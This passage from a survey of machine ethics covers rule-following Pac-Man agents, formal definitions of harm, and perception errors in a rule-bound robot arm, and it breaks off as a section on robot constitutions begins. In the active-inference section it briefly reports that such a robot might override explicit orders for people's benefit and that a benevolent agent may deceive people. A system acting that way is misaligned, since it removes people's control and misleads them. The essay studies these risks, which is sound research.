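At each move, the supervisor writes the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts as facts. It adds rules that connect the prohibition to the available moves, such as "if an edible ghost is within reach to the north and eating it is forbidden, moving north is forbidden". The theorem prover SPINdle derives the consequences in 1.1 milliseconds on average. The supervisor removes the forbidden moves, and the agent's learned policy chooses among the rest.

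The table shows results over 1,000 games for an agent that had learned to hunt ghosts.

| Rules | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,607.6 | 1.74 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,209.9 | 0.043 |
| Eat no ghosts or power pellets | 13.9% | 28.4 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts, but after eating one, any are allowed | 91.4% | 1,231.7 | 0.097 |

The supervisor removed almost all the ghost-eating without reducing the share of games won. Neufeld and colleagues proved that only two kinds of position leave Pac-Man with no move that complies with the vegan rule, not even standing still. In one, ghosts threaten him from both sides, and in the other, a ghost traps him in a dead end.

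When no move complies with the rules, the supervisor looks for the lesser evil. For each move, it assumes that the move is obligatory, counts the rules that apply, and subtracts the number that this assumption defeats. It then recommends the move with the highest score. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from a principle that the seventh-century Indian philosopher Kumārila discussed for conflicts among Vedic commands. The principle is to prefer the norm that conflicts with the fewest others. But the score doesn't reflect how much each rule matters. If one option breaks Ann's arm and violates one rule, while another violates two rules about paperwork, breaking her arm scores higher. A drafter could also double the weight of a rule by splitting it in two.

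Forbidding Pac-Man to eat power pellets prevented every violation, because the ghosts never became edible, but he then lost most games. The policy had learned to go for the pellets and did not take the ban into account. When the supervisor removed the policy's highest-ranked move, the next best was sometimes to stay put, and Pac-Man could wait there until a ghost ate him. Gordon's objection to blocking single actions applies here too.

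The last row shows a risk of tying permissions to violations. Pac-Man broke the rule in 55 games and ate 97 ghosts, more than twice as many as under the plain prohibition. Neufeld and colleagues think the extra points that followed a first violation influenced learning, so the agent more often got into positions where it could not avoid eating a ghost. They suggest withholding rewards that result from violations.

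They also tested a contrary-to-duty rule that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, he must do so while standing still. In one recorded position, every move broke the main rule, but moving east or west also broke the new rule, so the supervisor now recommended only stopping. This single example shows that the mechanism works, but not how often it helps.

### From filtering actions to training with penalties

The policy had been trained without the rules, so the next step was to use them in training. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, used the prover's conclusions to decide when to punish the agent, and reported that this worked whatever the size of the punishment. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, added a technique based on counting violations, to widen the range of rules that agents could learn.

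Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) did without the prover in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*. They described each violation in temporal logic and subtracted points whenever one occurred. Rewarding compliance instead could encourage an agent to prolong its task, because the agent also counts as complying with a rule whenever the rule does not apply.

The penalties must now reflect the priorities between rules. A 2025 version calculated penalties that enforce a strict ranking, in which any improvement on a higher rule outweighs any loss on a lower one. That calculation needed up to 256 gigabytes of memory for two rules. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) also objects to strict rankings in principle. A self-driving car whose highest rule is to avoid collisions will never leave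 the garage, because every trip carries some risk.

They therefore search for penalties by trial and error, training agents with different penalty values and scoring the results. A rule of rank *w* has weight *b*ʷ in the score, and the agent's ordinary reward has weight 1. With *b* = 10, one percentage point of compliance with a rule of rank 2 is worth ten points of compliance with a rule of rank 1. A very large *b* makes the ranking nearly strict, while a small one allows more trade-offs. Two rules may share a rank.

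The new tests include two rules that conflict. The higher-ranked rule requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before his score reaches 100, and the other forbids him to eat ghosts. A third rule requires him to give up a turn after eating one. The table gives violations per game for agents trained with PPO, a common learning algorithm.

| Rules used in training | Failed to eat a ghost in time | Ate a ghost | Failed to give up a turn | Games won |
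|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 3.64 | 3.39 | 85% |
| First two | 0.036 | 1.03 | – | 82% |
| All three | 0.033 | 1.10 | 0.003 | 90% |

Obeying the higher rule requires eating one ghost per game, so 1.03 violations of the lower rule is close to the minimum possible. The contrary-to-duty rule worked almost perfectly. But these results depend on the algorithm. With DQN, another common method, agents trained on the first two rules missed the deadline in about 41 per cent of games and won only 18 per cent. When agents learned from screen images, training on the conflicting rules failed altogether.

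Training in this way gives up two advantages of the supervisor. An owner who changes a rule has to retrain the agent. Training one policy for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core, and a full search trains 500 policies. There is also no derivation to show why the agent made a particular move, although the descriptions of violations remain readable.

### Who sets the priorities, and what happens in a tie

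In all these systems, people supply the priorities. The researchers decided that Pac-Man should rank eating a ghost above sparing one, and they also chose *b*. In DDL, someone must notice that two rules can conflict and then rank them. A code of 100 rules contains 4,950 pairs, most of which will never conflict, but someone has to find the ones that will.

Priorities can also come from the order in which people speak. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026), an agent infers what people consider permissible from what they tell it, and later statements override earlier ones. This suits a user who adds exceptions to her own instructions. With several users, anyone could cancel a safety officer's prohibition by speaking later, so the agent would also need to rank speakers.

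That work classifies conflicts by whether the two behaviours are equivalent, one entails the other, or they merely overlap. Forrester's case is of the second kind, because murdering gently entails murdering. But its definition of conflict covers only norms with inconsistent verdicts, such as "obligatory" and "optional". Rescuing Ann and rescuing Bob are both obligatory, so the two duties would conflict under this definition only if someone restated one as a prohibition, such as "do not leave Ann".

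A more detailed ranking would not settle that case either, because codes usually rank kinds of harm, such as injuries to people above damage to property, and Ann and Bob face the same kind. With prioritized defaults of equal strength, the robot finds two acceptable sets, one for each rescue. On a cautious reading, only what both sets support is obligatory, so the robot ought to rescue Ann or Bob. On a bolder reading, whatever either set supports is obligatory, so the robot has a duty to rescue Ann and a duty to rescue Bob, but no duty to rescue both. The cautious reading is more useful for choosing an action, while the bolder one preserves the fact that Ann and Bob each had a claim.

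DDL handles this case worse. Suppose each rescue has a rule in its favour and, because of the other person, an equally strong rule against it. The prover then derives neither the duties nor the prohibitions. Neufeld and colleagues count an action as weakly permitted when nothing forbids it, so the robot may rescue Ann, rescue Bob or stand still. To rule out standing still, a drafter has to add a rule against it for when someone within reach is in danger. In other settings, designers may want the robot to stop. Waldner and colleagues, for example, had their robot arm stop moving if two of its obligations conflicted.

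The supervisor sends all the tied actions to the agent's policy, which chooses the one with the highest expected reward. This is harmless in Pac-Man, but a warehouse robot rewarded for fast deliveries might save whichever worker was nearer its next pallet. A designer who objects could have the robot choose at random.

Even if the robot is right to save Bob, it should at least call for help for Ann. One could write this as a contrary-to-duty rule that applies when the robot had a duty to rescue her and did not. In DDL that rule would never take effect, because the tie prevented the prover from deriving the duty. Instead, the drafter has to make the call for help depend on Ann being under a shelf.

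## Defining harm itself

A code can rank injuries to people above damage to property without defining "injury", and the 2006 formula for the First Law does not define "injurious" either. Philosophers have tried to define harm, but in 2012 Ben Bradley called the notion "a Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with better-behaved notions. In 2022 two groups of computer scientists published definitions that a program can evaluate if someone supplies the inputs.

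### Worse off than otherwise

Most definitions of harm start from a comparison. On the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off on balance had the agent not performed it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes this account as the most widely accepted.

The words "on balance" allow for treatments that hurt now and help later. A painful injection that prevents a serious illness does not harm the patient, because she would have been worse off without it. A dont-disturb constraint on "Ann is not in pain" would forbid the injection, since the constraint applies to every intermediate state. But someone has to choose the period over which to weigh the effects. A drug that relieves pain for ten years and then damages the liver is harmless over five years but may be harmful over twenty.

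Other cases also count against the account, including cases of preemption, in which one cause acts before another that would have produced the same result, as when Franz killed a prisoner whom his colleague would otherwise have killed. In Bradley's example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball would have killed him, so the account implies that the heart attack did not harm him.

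The account also implies that failing to benefit someone always harms them. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on this account Batman has harmed him. A robot forbidden to cause harm in this sense would break the rule whenever it withheld a favour.

### Counterfactual harm

Richens and colleagues quantify the comparison using a structural causal model, which is a set of variables, each with an equation that computes its value from its causes. The remaining uncertainty comes from background factors, such as a patient's genes. Given their values, the equations determine everything else. To find out what would have happened under another action, one keeps the background factors the same, changes the action and recomputes the outcome.

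The comparison is with a default action ā, which the user chooses and which need not be "do nothing". Let a be the actual action, x the circumstances, y the outcome and U the utility to the person affected. With finitely many outcomes, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)},

where Y(ā) is the outcome that the default would have produced and the sum runs over every possible outcome y*. Each y* contributes the person's loss relative to it, weighted by its probability given what actually happened. The "max" stops cases in which the action helped from cancelling cases in which it hurt. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped, and expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between a and ā.

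Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. In the model, half of all patients are robust enough to recover untreated, 40 per cent resist treatment 1, and 20 per cent are allergic to treatment 2. These three traits are independent.

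- Under treatment 1, a patient dies only if she resists it and is not robust, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. She would also have died untreated, so the expected harm is 0.
- Under treatment 2, a patient dies if she is allergic, which also has a probability of 0.2. Half of these patients were robust and would have recovered untreated, so the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

Here survival is worth 1, death is worth 0 and the default is no treatment. Both treatments save 80 per cent of patients, so an agent that maximizes survival is indifferent between them. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1. They give an agent this preference by having it maximize U − λh, where λ measures its aversion to causing harm. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

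No trial could measure the figure of 0.1, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. The harm would be 0 if all the allergic patients were too weak to recover untreated, and 0.2 if they were all robust. The death rates would be the same in every case, so the figure depends on the assumption that robustness and allergy are independent.

Harm aversion differs from ordinary caution. In another example, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her software assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, add a guaranteed $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and give back the $80. An assistant that penalizes variance never adds the $10, whatever the size of the penalty, and it cancels the investment if the penalty is large enough. Such an assistant does not distinguish losses it causes from losses the market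 would have caused anyway. A sufficiently harm-averse assistant adds the $10, because this cannot leave Alice worse off than leaving her investment alone.

### The theorem and the dosing experiment

Richens and colleagues call an objective "factual" if an agent can evaluate it using only data on circumstances, actions and outcomes. Ordinary reward functions are factual. They call an action strictly harmful if another action offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. They prove that for every factual objective, some change in how outcomes come about makes a strictly harmful choice optimal under that objective, even if the agent retrains after the change. The theorem holds when there are at least two actions besides the default and each action's best outcome is better than any other action's worst.

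Suppose, for example, that a designer penalizes deaths after treatment 2 so that the agent picks treatment 1. The treatments then swap mechanisms, so that treatment 1 kills the allergic patients and treatment 2 kills no one. Both still save 80 per cent of patients, so the data look the same and the agent keeps picking treatment 1, which is now strictly harmful.

A harm-averse agent avoids this mistake only if it learns of the swap. Richens and colleagues prove that their objective is never strictly harmful, but the proof calculates h from the true model after the change. An agent that still used the old model would make the same mistake, and outcome data would not correct it. The theorem therefore shows that avoiding this kind of harm requires causal knowledge, but not that an agent with a counterfactual objective will have it.

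They also tried the method on a dose-response model for aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, learned from a meta-analysis of randomized trials. Utility was the reduction in symptoms, and the default was a dose of zero. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. A lower dose could reduce expected harm by 90 per cent while giving up only 2 per cent of the treatment effect.

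These figures come from a model, not from patients on the lower dose. "Harm" here means symptoms that would have been milder without the drug. The utility function does not include side effects, which most patients would count as the main harm of a drug.

### Which default, and which consequences

The choice of default distinguishes harming someone from failing to benefit them. If Batman's default is to keep his golf clubs, keeping them causes no harm. When a customer has already paid for clubs, the natural default is for the shop clerk to hand them over, so withholding them is harmful. A doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1 harms some patients by leaving them untreated, while a bystander who does nothing only fails to benefit them.

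Suppose a thief steals a man's golf clubs a moment before a second thief would have. By the formula above, the first thief caused no harm, because the man would have lost them anyway. To handle such cases of preemption, Richens and colleagues let the user choose causal paths to exclude. If the second thief's behaviour is held fixed as it actually was, so that he steals nothing, the man would have kept his clubs, and the first thief did harm him.

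The equations do not determine when to exclude a causal path. Richens and colleagues compare two cases with identical causal models. In one, a thief steals $1 from a man and thereby stops a better thief from stealing $2 from him. In the other, a bystander shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. They find harm in the robbery by holding the better thief's behaviour fixed, and no harm in the shooting by letting the torturer's behaviour vary. They argue that the first calculation measures an act's direct harm and the second its overall harm. That is reasonable, but anyone writing a rule for a robot must specify which kind of harm it forbids.

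### Actual causation and a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, account for preemption in their definition of harm. They also use structural causal models, but add Halpern's account of actual causation. On this account, doing a rather than a′ causes outcome o rather than o′ if a and o both occurred, and a′ would have led to o′ with some set of other variables held at their actual values. If that set is empty, this is the ordinary test of whether o would have happened but for a.

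An action a with outcome o then harms a person if two conditions hold:

- H1: the utility of o is below a default utility d.
- H2: there is an alternative a′ and an outcome o′ such that a rather than a′ causes o rather than o′, and o′ is better for her.

*Strict* harm adds a third condition, H3, that a′ would not actually have led to something worse than o. The default is now a level of well-being instead of an action.

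In Batman's case, the cannonball kills him only if his heart is still beating, so in fact it did not kill him. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and if d is the utility of being alive, it harmed him.

The case of Robin's golf clubs satisfies H2, but not H1 if d is his utility without them. If Robin were a caddy who had received new clubs every season, d would be higher and keeping the clubs from him would harm him. Similarly, Beckers and colleagues argue that a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, but not in European countries where waiters do not expect one.

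A rescuer pulls a drowning woman out of a river and accidentally breaks her arm. If the model's only alternative is to let her drown, the rescue did not harm her. If the model also includes a rescue without a fracture, the verdict depends on d. The rescuer harmed her if d is the utility of being safe and uninjured, but not if d is the utility of drowning. Beckers and colleagues find the second value defensible, since surviving is presumably all that matters to someone in her position.

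They apply the definition to a self-driving car that will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds. Alerting the driver would give him 10 seconds to take over, which is too long, so the car steers into a fence and injures him. Let the utilities be 1 for no injury, 0.5 for hitting the fence and 0 for hitting the vehicle. The car did not hit the vehicle, and if we hold that fixed, not steering would have left the driver unhurt, so steering harmed him. It did not strictly harm him, because without it he would have crashed into the vehicle, which is worse. The driver replies that the car should have alerted him, because he could have swerved to safety in time. If the model includes that option and he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him.

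Richens and colleagues object that holding facts fixed can create harm where there was none. In their counterexample, a soldier is drowning and his officer decides not to attempt a rescue. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer did not, so the soldier would have died either way. But the first sharpshooter did not fire, and if we hold that fixed, a rescue would have saved the soldier. By H1 and H2, the officer therefore harmed him. H3 does not rule out this verdict, because the soldier would have been no worse off with the attempt.

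Beckers and colleagues object in turn that an agent that takes the default action can never cause harm under the definition of Richens and colleagues, since the action and the baseline are the same. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe reaction, a default of "follow the guidelines" gives zero harm. Richens and colleagues answer that the question calls for a different default, no treatment. The two counterexamples show that a definition based on a default action requires the user to choose a suitable baseline for each question, while one based on actual causation can itself select an irrelevant fact to hold fixed.

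### How much harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, measure the harm relative to one alternative outcome o′ as

max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)},

where u is utility, and take the largest value over all the alternatives that satisfy the causal condition. The person's loss is measured from the default or from the better outcome, whichever is lower, so nobody can suffer harm by missing an outcome that was never available. The table applies both approaches to the two treatments, with d set at the utility of a cure.

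| Option | Deaths | Harm compared with no treatment | Harm compared with every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0 | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 20% | 0 | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 20% | 10% | 20% |

The last column counts every death under treatment 2, because the drug killed the patient before the disease could. Treatment 2 would have cured four-fifths of the 20 per cent who die under treatment 1, which gives 16 per cent. The 46 per cent for no treatment is not in the paper but follows by the same reasoning, because 92 per cent of those who die untreated would have survived under at least one treatment.

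Beckers and colleagues argue that the third column is a poor guide, because a hospital that treated nobody would harm nobody. This is a problem for a rule that only minimizes harm. Richens and colleagues' agent also counts benefits, and with these numbers it would prefer no treatment to treatment 2 only if λ were above 3. Richens and colleagues object that the last column counts treatment 1 as harmful only by comparison with treatment 2, although treatment 1 never leaves a patient worse off than no treatment would. The harm listed for treatment 1 would fall from 16 per cent to zero if the hospital stopped stocking treatment 2.

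Changing the default utility, d, can reverse which treatment minimizes expected harm. Suppose medication keeps a patient stable with a utility of 0.5, while surgery has a 99 per cent chance of a complete cure, with a utility of 1, and a 1 per cent chance of killing the patient. With d = 1, the formula gives an expected harm of 0.495 for medication and 0.005 for surgery. With d = 0.5, medication's expected harm falls to 0, while surgery's stays at 0.005. Beckers and colleagues suggest the lower default for a patient who has grown used to the medication, so that minimizing harm avoids risking a condition that is good enough.

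For adding up harm across people, Beckers and colleagues propose a penalty when a policy's harm falls disproportionately on an identifiable group. They also allow probabilities to be weighted to match how people react to risk. In their example, a driverless car that travels at the speed limit has a fatal accident once in a million trips, and driving at 80 per cent of the limit halves the risk. Most people still prefer the faster car. A function that rounds such small probabilities down to zero reproduces this preference, so the faster car counts as less harmful. These weights may describe consumers accurately, but a safety rule that used them would give no weight to fatal accidents because people tend to ignore them.

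### Whether harm needs counterfactuals

Some statisticians prefer an "interventionist" definition, under which a new treatment is harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of the existing one, a difference that a trial can measure. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2024) reports a general result that counterfactual and interventionist analyses always agree on whether there is harm, so people who use either will make the same decisions in uncontroversial settings. This agreement cannot extend to the penalty λh, because the two treatments above have the same expected utility but different values of h.

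Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, argue that counterfactual comparisons can lead a hospital to rank treatments in a circle. They imagine three ways to treat latent tuberculosis and score the outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure).

| Treatment | Outcomes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1); 5/6 still have latent disease (4) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively resistant disease (2); 1/2 are cured but have side effects (5) | 3.5 |
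| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop less resistant disease (3); 1/6 are fully cured (6) | 3.5 |

Suppose a hospital changes treatment whenever at least as many patients would gain as would lose. Between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients would do better on strong antibiotics than on none, so it adopts them. Between 1/2 and 2/3 would also do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, so it changes again. But between 2/3 and 5/6 would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics, so it goes back to no treatment.

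The cycle arises because this rule counts patients, ignores how much each gains or loses, and moves the baseline after every change. With a fixed default, the objective of Richens and colleagues gives each treatment a single score, so no cycle is possible. If the default is the treatment in use, any positive λ penalizes every change here, because the averages are equal and some patients would lose. The hospital then keeps whichever treatment it started with.

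Expected utility avoids both results, but it cannot distinguish a drug that kills some patients from one that fails to save them. A patient who does not know whether she is allergic has an 80 per cent chance of survival with either drug and may not care about the distinction, but a rule that a robot may not *injure* anyone depends on it.

A designer can also limit counterfactual harm instead of penalizing it. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) concerns systems that suggest a set of possible answers to a human expert. Such a system does harm only where the expert would have been right without it. The user sets a limit on average harm, and the method searches for all the system settings that stay below it. Under certain assumptions, observational data are enough to estimate or bound that average.

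### The First Law as a preference about another agent

Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, define harm without a default or an alternative action. They work in active inference, a framework in which an agent's model of the world also encodes its preferences, so that the agent acts to make its experience probable under its own model. A person's harm at a given time is

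harm = −log P(d),

where P(d) is the probability that her model assigns to her data d, meaning what she has experienced so far. Experience to which her model gives a probability of 50 per cent has a harm of about 0.7, and a probability of 1 per cent gives 4.6.

In their version of the First Law, the robot estimates this quantity for a person and chooses the actions a that minimize

G = D[P(H | a, d) ‖ P(H | d)] + E[−log P(o | H, d)].

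Here H is the person's harm, d is now the robot's own data, and o is what the robot will observe. The first term, called risk, measures how far the predicted distribution of her harm is from a preferred distribution, which the designer concentrates on low values. The second, called ambiguity, is lower when the robot's observations reveal more about her state, so the robot has a reason to ask how she is.

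Like the 2006 formula, this law covers inaction as well as injury. But a robot that cannot prevent every injury does not face a contradiction, because the law expresses a preference. Da Costa and colleagues suggest that the other two laws would follow from experience, because disobedience makes people's experience improbable under their own models and a robot has to survive to prevent harm. However, the robot would also override explicit orders when it judged that this made people better off, so Da Costa and colleagues suggest limiting its powers until it understands people well enough.

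The risk term can favour a more dangerous action because it rewards matching the preferred distribution. Suppose harm is either low or high, and the designer sets the preferred probability of low harm at 99 per cent and of high harm at 1 per cent. An action that is certain to keep harm low has a risk of about 0.01. An action with a 1 per cent chance of high harm matches the preferred distribution exactly and has a risk of zero, so if the two actions are equally informative, the robot takes the dangerous one. To prevent this, the designer has to make the preferred probability of high harm negligible.

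It is also doubtful that improbable experiences are harmful. A lottery win is improbable but does no harm, while someone with chronic pain is harmed by it even though she expects it every morning. One answer within active inference is that P describes how things should go from the person's point of view and is not a plain forecast. But then someone has to separate her preferences from her forecasts, which is difficult because her behaviour reflects both. A robot could also reduce the measured harm by lowering her expectations. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that even a benevolent agent may deceive people for their own good. They describe the scheme as a conceptual illustration, since agents that can learn other agents' models in this way do not yet exist.

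### What each definition requires

| Definition | Baseline | Causal knowledge | Measure of welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative account | What would have happened without the action | Enough to say what that is | Better or worse on balance |
| Counterfactual harm | A default action and, in some cases, a choice of paths | A full causal model | Numerical utility |
| Causal definition | A default utility and a list of alternatives | A full causal model, including intermediate events | Numerical utility |
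| Interventionist harm | The existing treatment | Average results of each treatment | Numerical utility |
| Active inference | A preferred distribution of harm | A model of the world that includes the person's own model | Probability under her model |

Each of these definitions still depends on an undefined judgment. "Injurious" used to express that judgment, and now people make it when they choose the utilities, the baseline or the preferred distribution. Two people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a suffering patient by ending his life can both accept H1 and H2 and choose different values for the default d. Beckers and colleagues regard this as a strength and give no general method for choosing the default. They also leave open whose utility counts, though they suggest that one might use the parent's when a parent refuses a child ice cream.

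The move does make disagreements easier to resolve. The driver and the manufacturer of the self-driving car disagree about whether he could have swerved to safety if alerted. Tests of drivers could help settle that, but not whether he was entitled to expect a journey without injury, which is a question about d. Users of side-effect measures face similar choices about the model and the baseline. A court can make such choices after an accident, when it knows the details, but the designer of a warehouse robot has to make them in advance for every situation in which the robot will apply the rule.

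## Linking the words of a rule to sensors and situations

A designer who has settled what counts as an injury still has to build a robot that can recognize a person. In CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), Robin Murphy, who studies rescue robots, recalls hearing a researcher tell the press that a robot met the First Law because it could avoid people. The robot actually avoided heat sources, which included people because they are warm.

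Grounding means deciding from sensor data whether a term in a rule applies to the present situation. The robot in Murphy's story grounded "human being" by treating any warm object as a human and anything else as not. It would steer around a radiator, and it might drive into someone whose insulated suit hid her body heat. A better definition of harm would not correct either mistake. The First Law also requires more than avoiding people, since a robot that finds someone trapped under rubble must help.

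### One rule about soda cans

Briggs (2012), in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, deliberately made the ethics trivial so that any misconduct by his robot would have to come from what it knows. The robot's only rule is that it is unethical to knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. It stands in a room with several coloured towers and knows that the red one belongs to someone who is absent and the rest belong to the operator. Briggs imagined a series of robots and how each would fail, but ran no trials.

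| Robot | What it does | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | Refuses the order to knock down the red tower | The operator steers it in front of the tower and orders it to go straight |
| GI-1 | Also refuses to go straight when that would hit the tower | The operator claims that its sensor is faulty and the tower is really green |
| GI-2 | Also trusts its own sensors over the operator's word | The operator claims that the owner has given the red tower away to the operator |
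| GI/PS-1 | Also stops believing the operator after any order that would break the rule | A user who has mixed up the towers cannot explain the mistake, and the robot becomes useless |

"GI" stands for "gullible idiot" and "PS" for "paranoid skeptic". M1 fails because its model does not list the fall of the tower as an effect of going straight. A programmer can easily add that effect, but the red tower may also be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower may topple into it. If the robot can throw things or repaint towers, there are still more effects to list. Repainting is especially awkward because the robot identifies owners by colour.

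GI-2 has a different problem, because no sensor detects ownership, which can change in a conversation that the robot did not hear. The robot has to rely on what people tell it and judge whether they are lying, mistaken or right. Briggs suggests that before treating the operator as dishonest, the robot should establish that the operator knows the rule, realizes the order will destroy the tower, and still wants it done. If the robot replies that going straight would knock down the red tower, an honest operator will apologize and withdraw the order.

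A dishonest operator can also lie when answering these questions. Briggs offers no full solution but compares the robot to a doctor who must decide whether a patient asking for painkillers is in pain or addicted. The robot therefore needs a model of other minds to apply the rule, even though the rule refers only to cans and owners.

### A law for a robot arm

Waldner and colleagues measured how often grounding errors make a robot break its rules. Their simulated arm pushes a 9 cm cube across a three-by-three grid of 13.3 cm cells. The cube starts in one of the eight outer cells and has to reach the opposite one, so the direct route always crosses the centre cell, which is off-limits. Each agent completed 400 runs, 50 variations of each of the eight tasks.

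The arm does not receive the cube's position. It has a camera image and the state of its own joints, and it works out the rest in four steps:

1. A world model, which is a learned program that predicts the results of actions, converts the image into a list of numbers and predicts how a push would change them.
2. Further trained programs, called probes, convert these numbers into a position for the cube and a colour for a sign beside the grid.
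3. The positions and colours become facts, such as "the cube is in cell 4", from which a DDL program derives what is obligatory or permitted.
4. A planner explores sequences of up to three pushes, carries out the first push of the one it selects, and starts again.

The sign creates exceptions to the ban on the centre cell. While the sign is yellow, the robot must take the cube to a yellow cell, like a visitor scanning a key card at a checkpoint. The sign then turns green, which permits the centre cell. If the cube has already been there, the sign turns red instead, the rules about the centre cell conflict with each other, and another rule requires the robot to stop.

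Three agents shared this equipment and differed only in how they used the verdicts. The "realistic" agent ignored them. The "social" agent discarded every push that it predicted would break the law. The "deviant" agent counted each violation as 6.7 cm of extra distance from the goal.

The realistic agent reached the goal in 99.8 per cent of runs, the deviant agent in 95.8 per cent and the social agent in 66.2 per cent. The social agent complied with the law in 64.7 per cent of runs, 5.9 times as often as the realistic agent. Waldner and colleagues attribute the social agent's lower success rate to its violations rather than to its obedience. When it broke the law, the sign turned red and the agent had to stop.

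The agent also responded to changes in the law. When it could push the cube to the centre, it did so on 7.4 per cent of occasions while the centre was off-limits and 53.5 per cent while the sign permitted it.

In a second experiment, the researchers added a rule partway through each run that obliged the robot to return the cube to its starting cell. The cube was then in the centre in 152 of the 400 runs, and in 112 of these the change cancelled an existing permission. Amending the rules can thus put a robot in violation before it has done anything wrong. Because of the duty to leave a forbidden cell, the robot moved the cube out by the next step in 114 of the 152 runs. The cube returned to its starting cell in 329 of the 400 runs.

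### Errors about where the cube is

To find out how many violations came from perception, Waldner and colleagues gave the social agent the cube's true position from the simulator. This version, the "oracle", complied in 93 per cent of runs. They attribute the 28.3-percentage-point difference to learned perception, and the oracle's remaining violations to limits of the simulated environment.

The predicted positions differed from the actual ones by a median of 1.9 cm and a mean of 3.1 cm. One prediction in ten was off by more than 6.7 cm (half a cell), and one in a hundred by more than 19 cm (over a whole cell). A 9 cm cube in the middle of a 13.3 cm cell has only about 2 cm to spare on each side, so even with a typical error, the prediction can miss that an edge crosses the line. The DDL program then draws a valid inference from a false premise and approves an illegal push.

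One remedy is to have the planner treat the cube as larger than it is. A safety margin of 4 cm raised compliance from 64.7 to 88.7 per cent, and the success rate also rose because fewer violations meant fewer forced stops. The researchers leave open how to choose the best margin. A margin cannot cover the largest errors, because one of 19 cm would leave the cube no legal position on the grid.

Perception errors also triggered duties that did not apply. The system concluded 129 times that the social agent had to move the cube out of the forbidden cell, and in 68 of these cases the cube was not there. The compliance rate does not reflect these mistaken duties. If a robot had a duty to call an ambulance after hitting someone, the same error rate would make more than half of its calls unnecessary.

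The researchers could count these errors because the system logs every rule that applies, the facts behind it and the conclusion. Comparing the log with the simulator's true positions shows whether each error came from perception or reasoning. A real warehouse has no record of true positions, so someone would have to install a second, more accurate way of measuring them.

### What counts as being in the cell

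Even with perfect perception, someone has to decide what "in the cell" means. The cube could count as in the cell when its centre is there or when any part of it is. The rule could apply during the whole push or only when the cube comes to rest. Waldner and colleagues rescored the same runs under all four combinations. The table shows how often each agent complied with the ban on the centre cell.

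| Reading | Realistic | Social | Deviant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube's centre, at rest | 35.2% | 97.8% | 68.0% |
| Cube's centre, whole path | 13.8% | 94.8% | 55.7% |
| Any part of the cube, at rest | 13.0% | 83.3% | 49.7% |
| Any part of the cube, whole path | 11.3% | 65.5% | 44.8% |

The main experiment used the strictest reading, shown in the last row. The social agent's figure there is 65.5 per cent for this one rule, compared with 64.7 per cent for the full set of laws. Under the most lenient reading, the same behavior counts as almost perfect compliance. The agents did not replan for each reading, so the table does not show how well they could have obeyed each one.

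The right reading depends on the rule's purpose. Any contact matters if the cell contains wet paint, but a cube can pass harmlessly through a loading bay that must stay free. Waldner and colleagues used two readings at once, because they counted the cube as having reached its goal when its centre was in the goal cell. A cube straddling a line could therefore have arrived in one cell while trespassing in the next. They call this an ad hoc engineering judgment and propose that each rule state the reading its drafters intended, so that others can check the engineer's choice.

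### Constitutions in plain language

A designer can now give a rule to a learned model in English instead of writing formulas and training a probe for each term. In 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues wrote that machines were unable to work directly with natural language. Roboticists raised the same objection to Asimov's laws in 2009: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, quote that remark and report that it no longer applies. They place a list of rules, called a robot constitution, at the start of the input to a vision-language model, which accepts images and text and answers in text. The model then judges whether an instruction would violate the constitution in a given situation.

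To test such judgments, they built the ASIMOV benchmark from three kinds of material:

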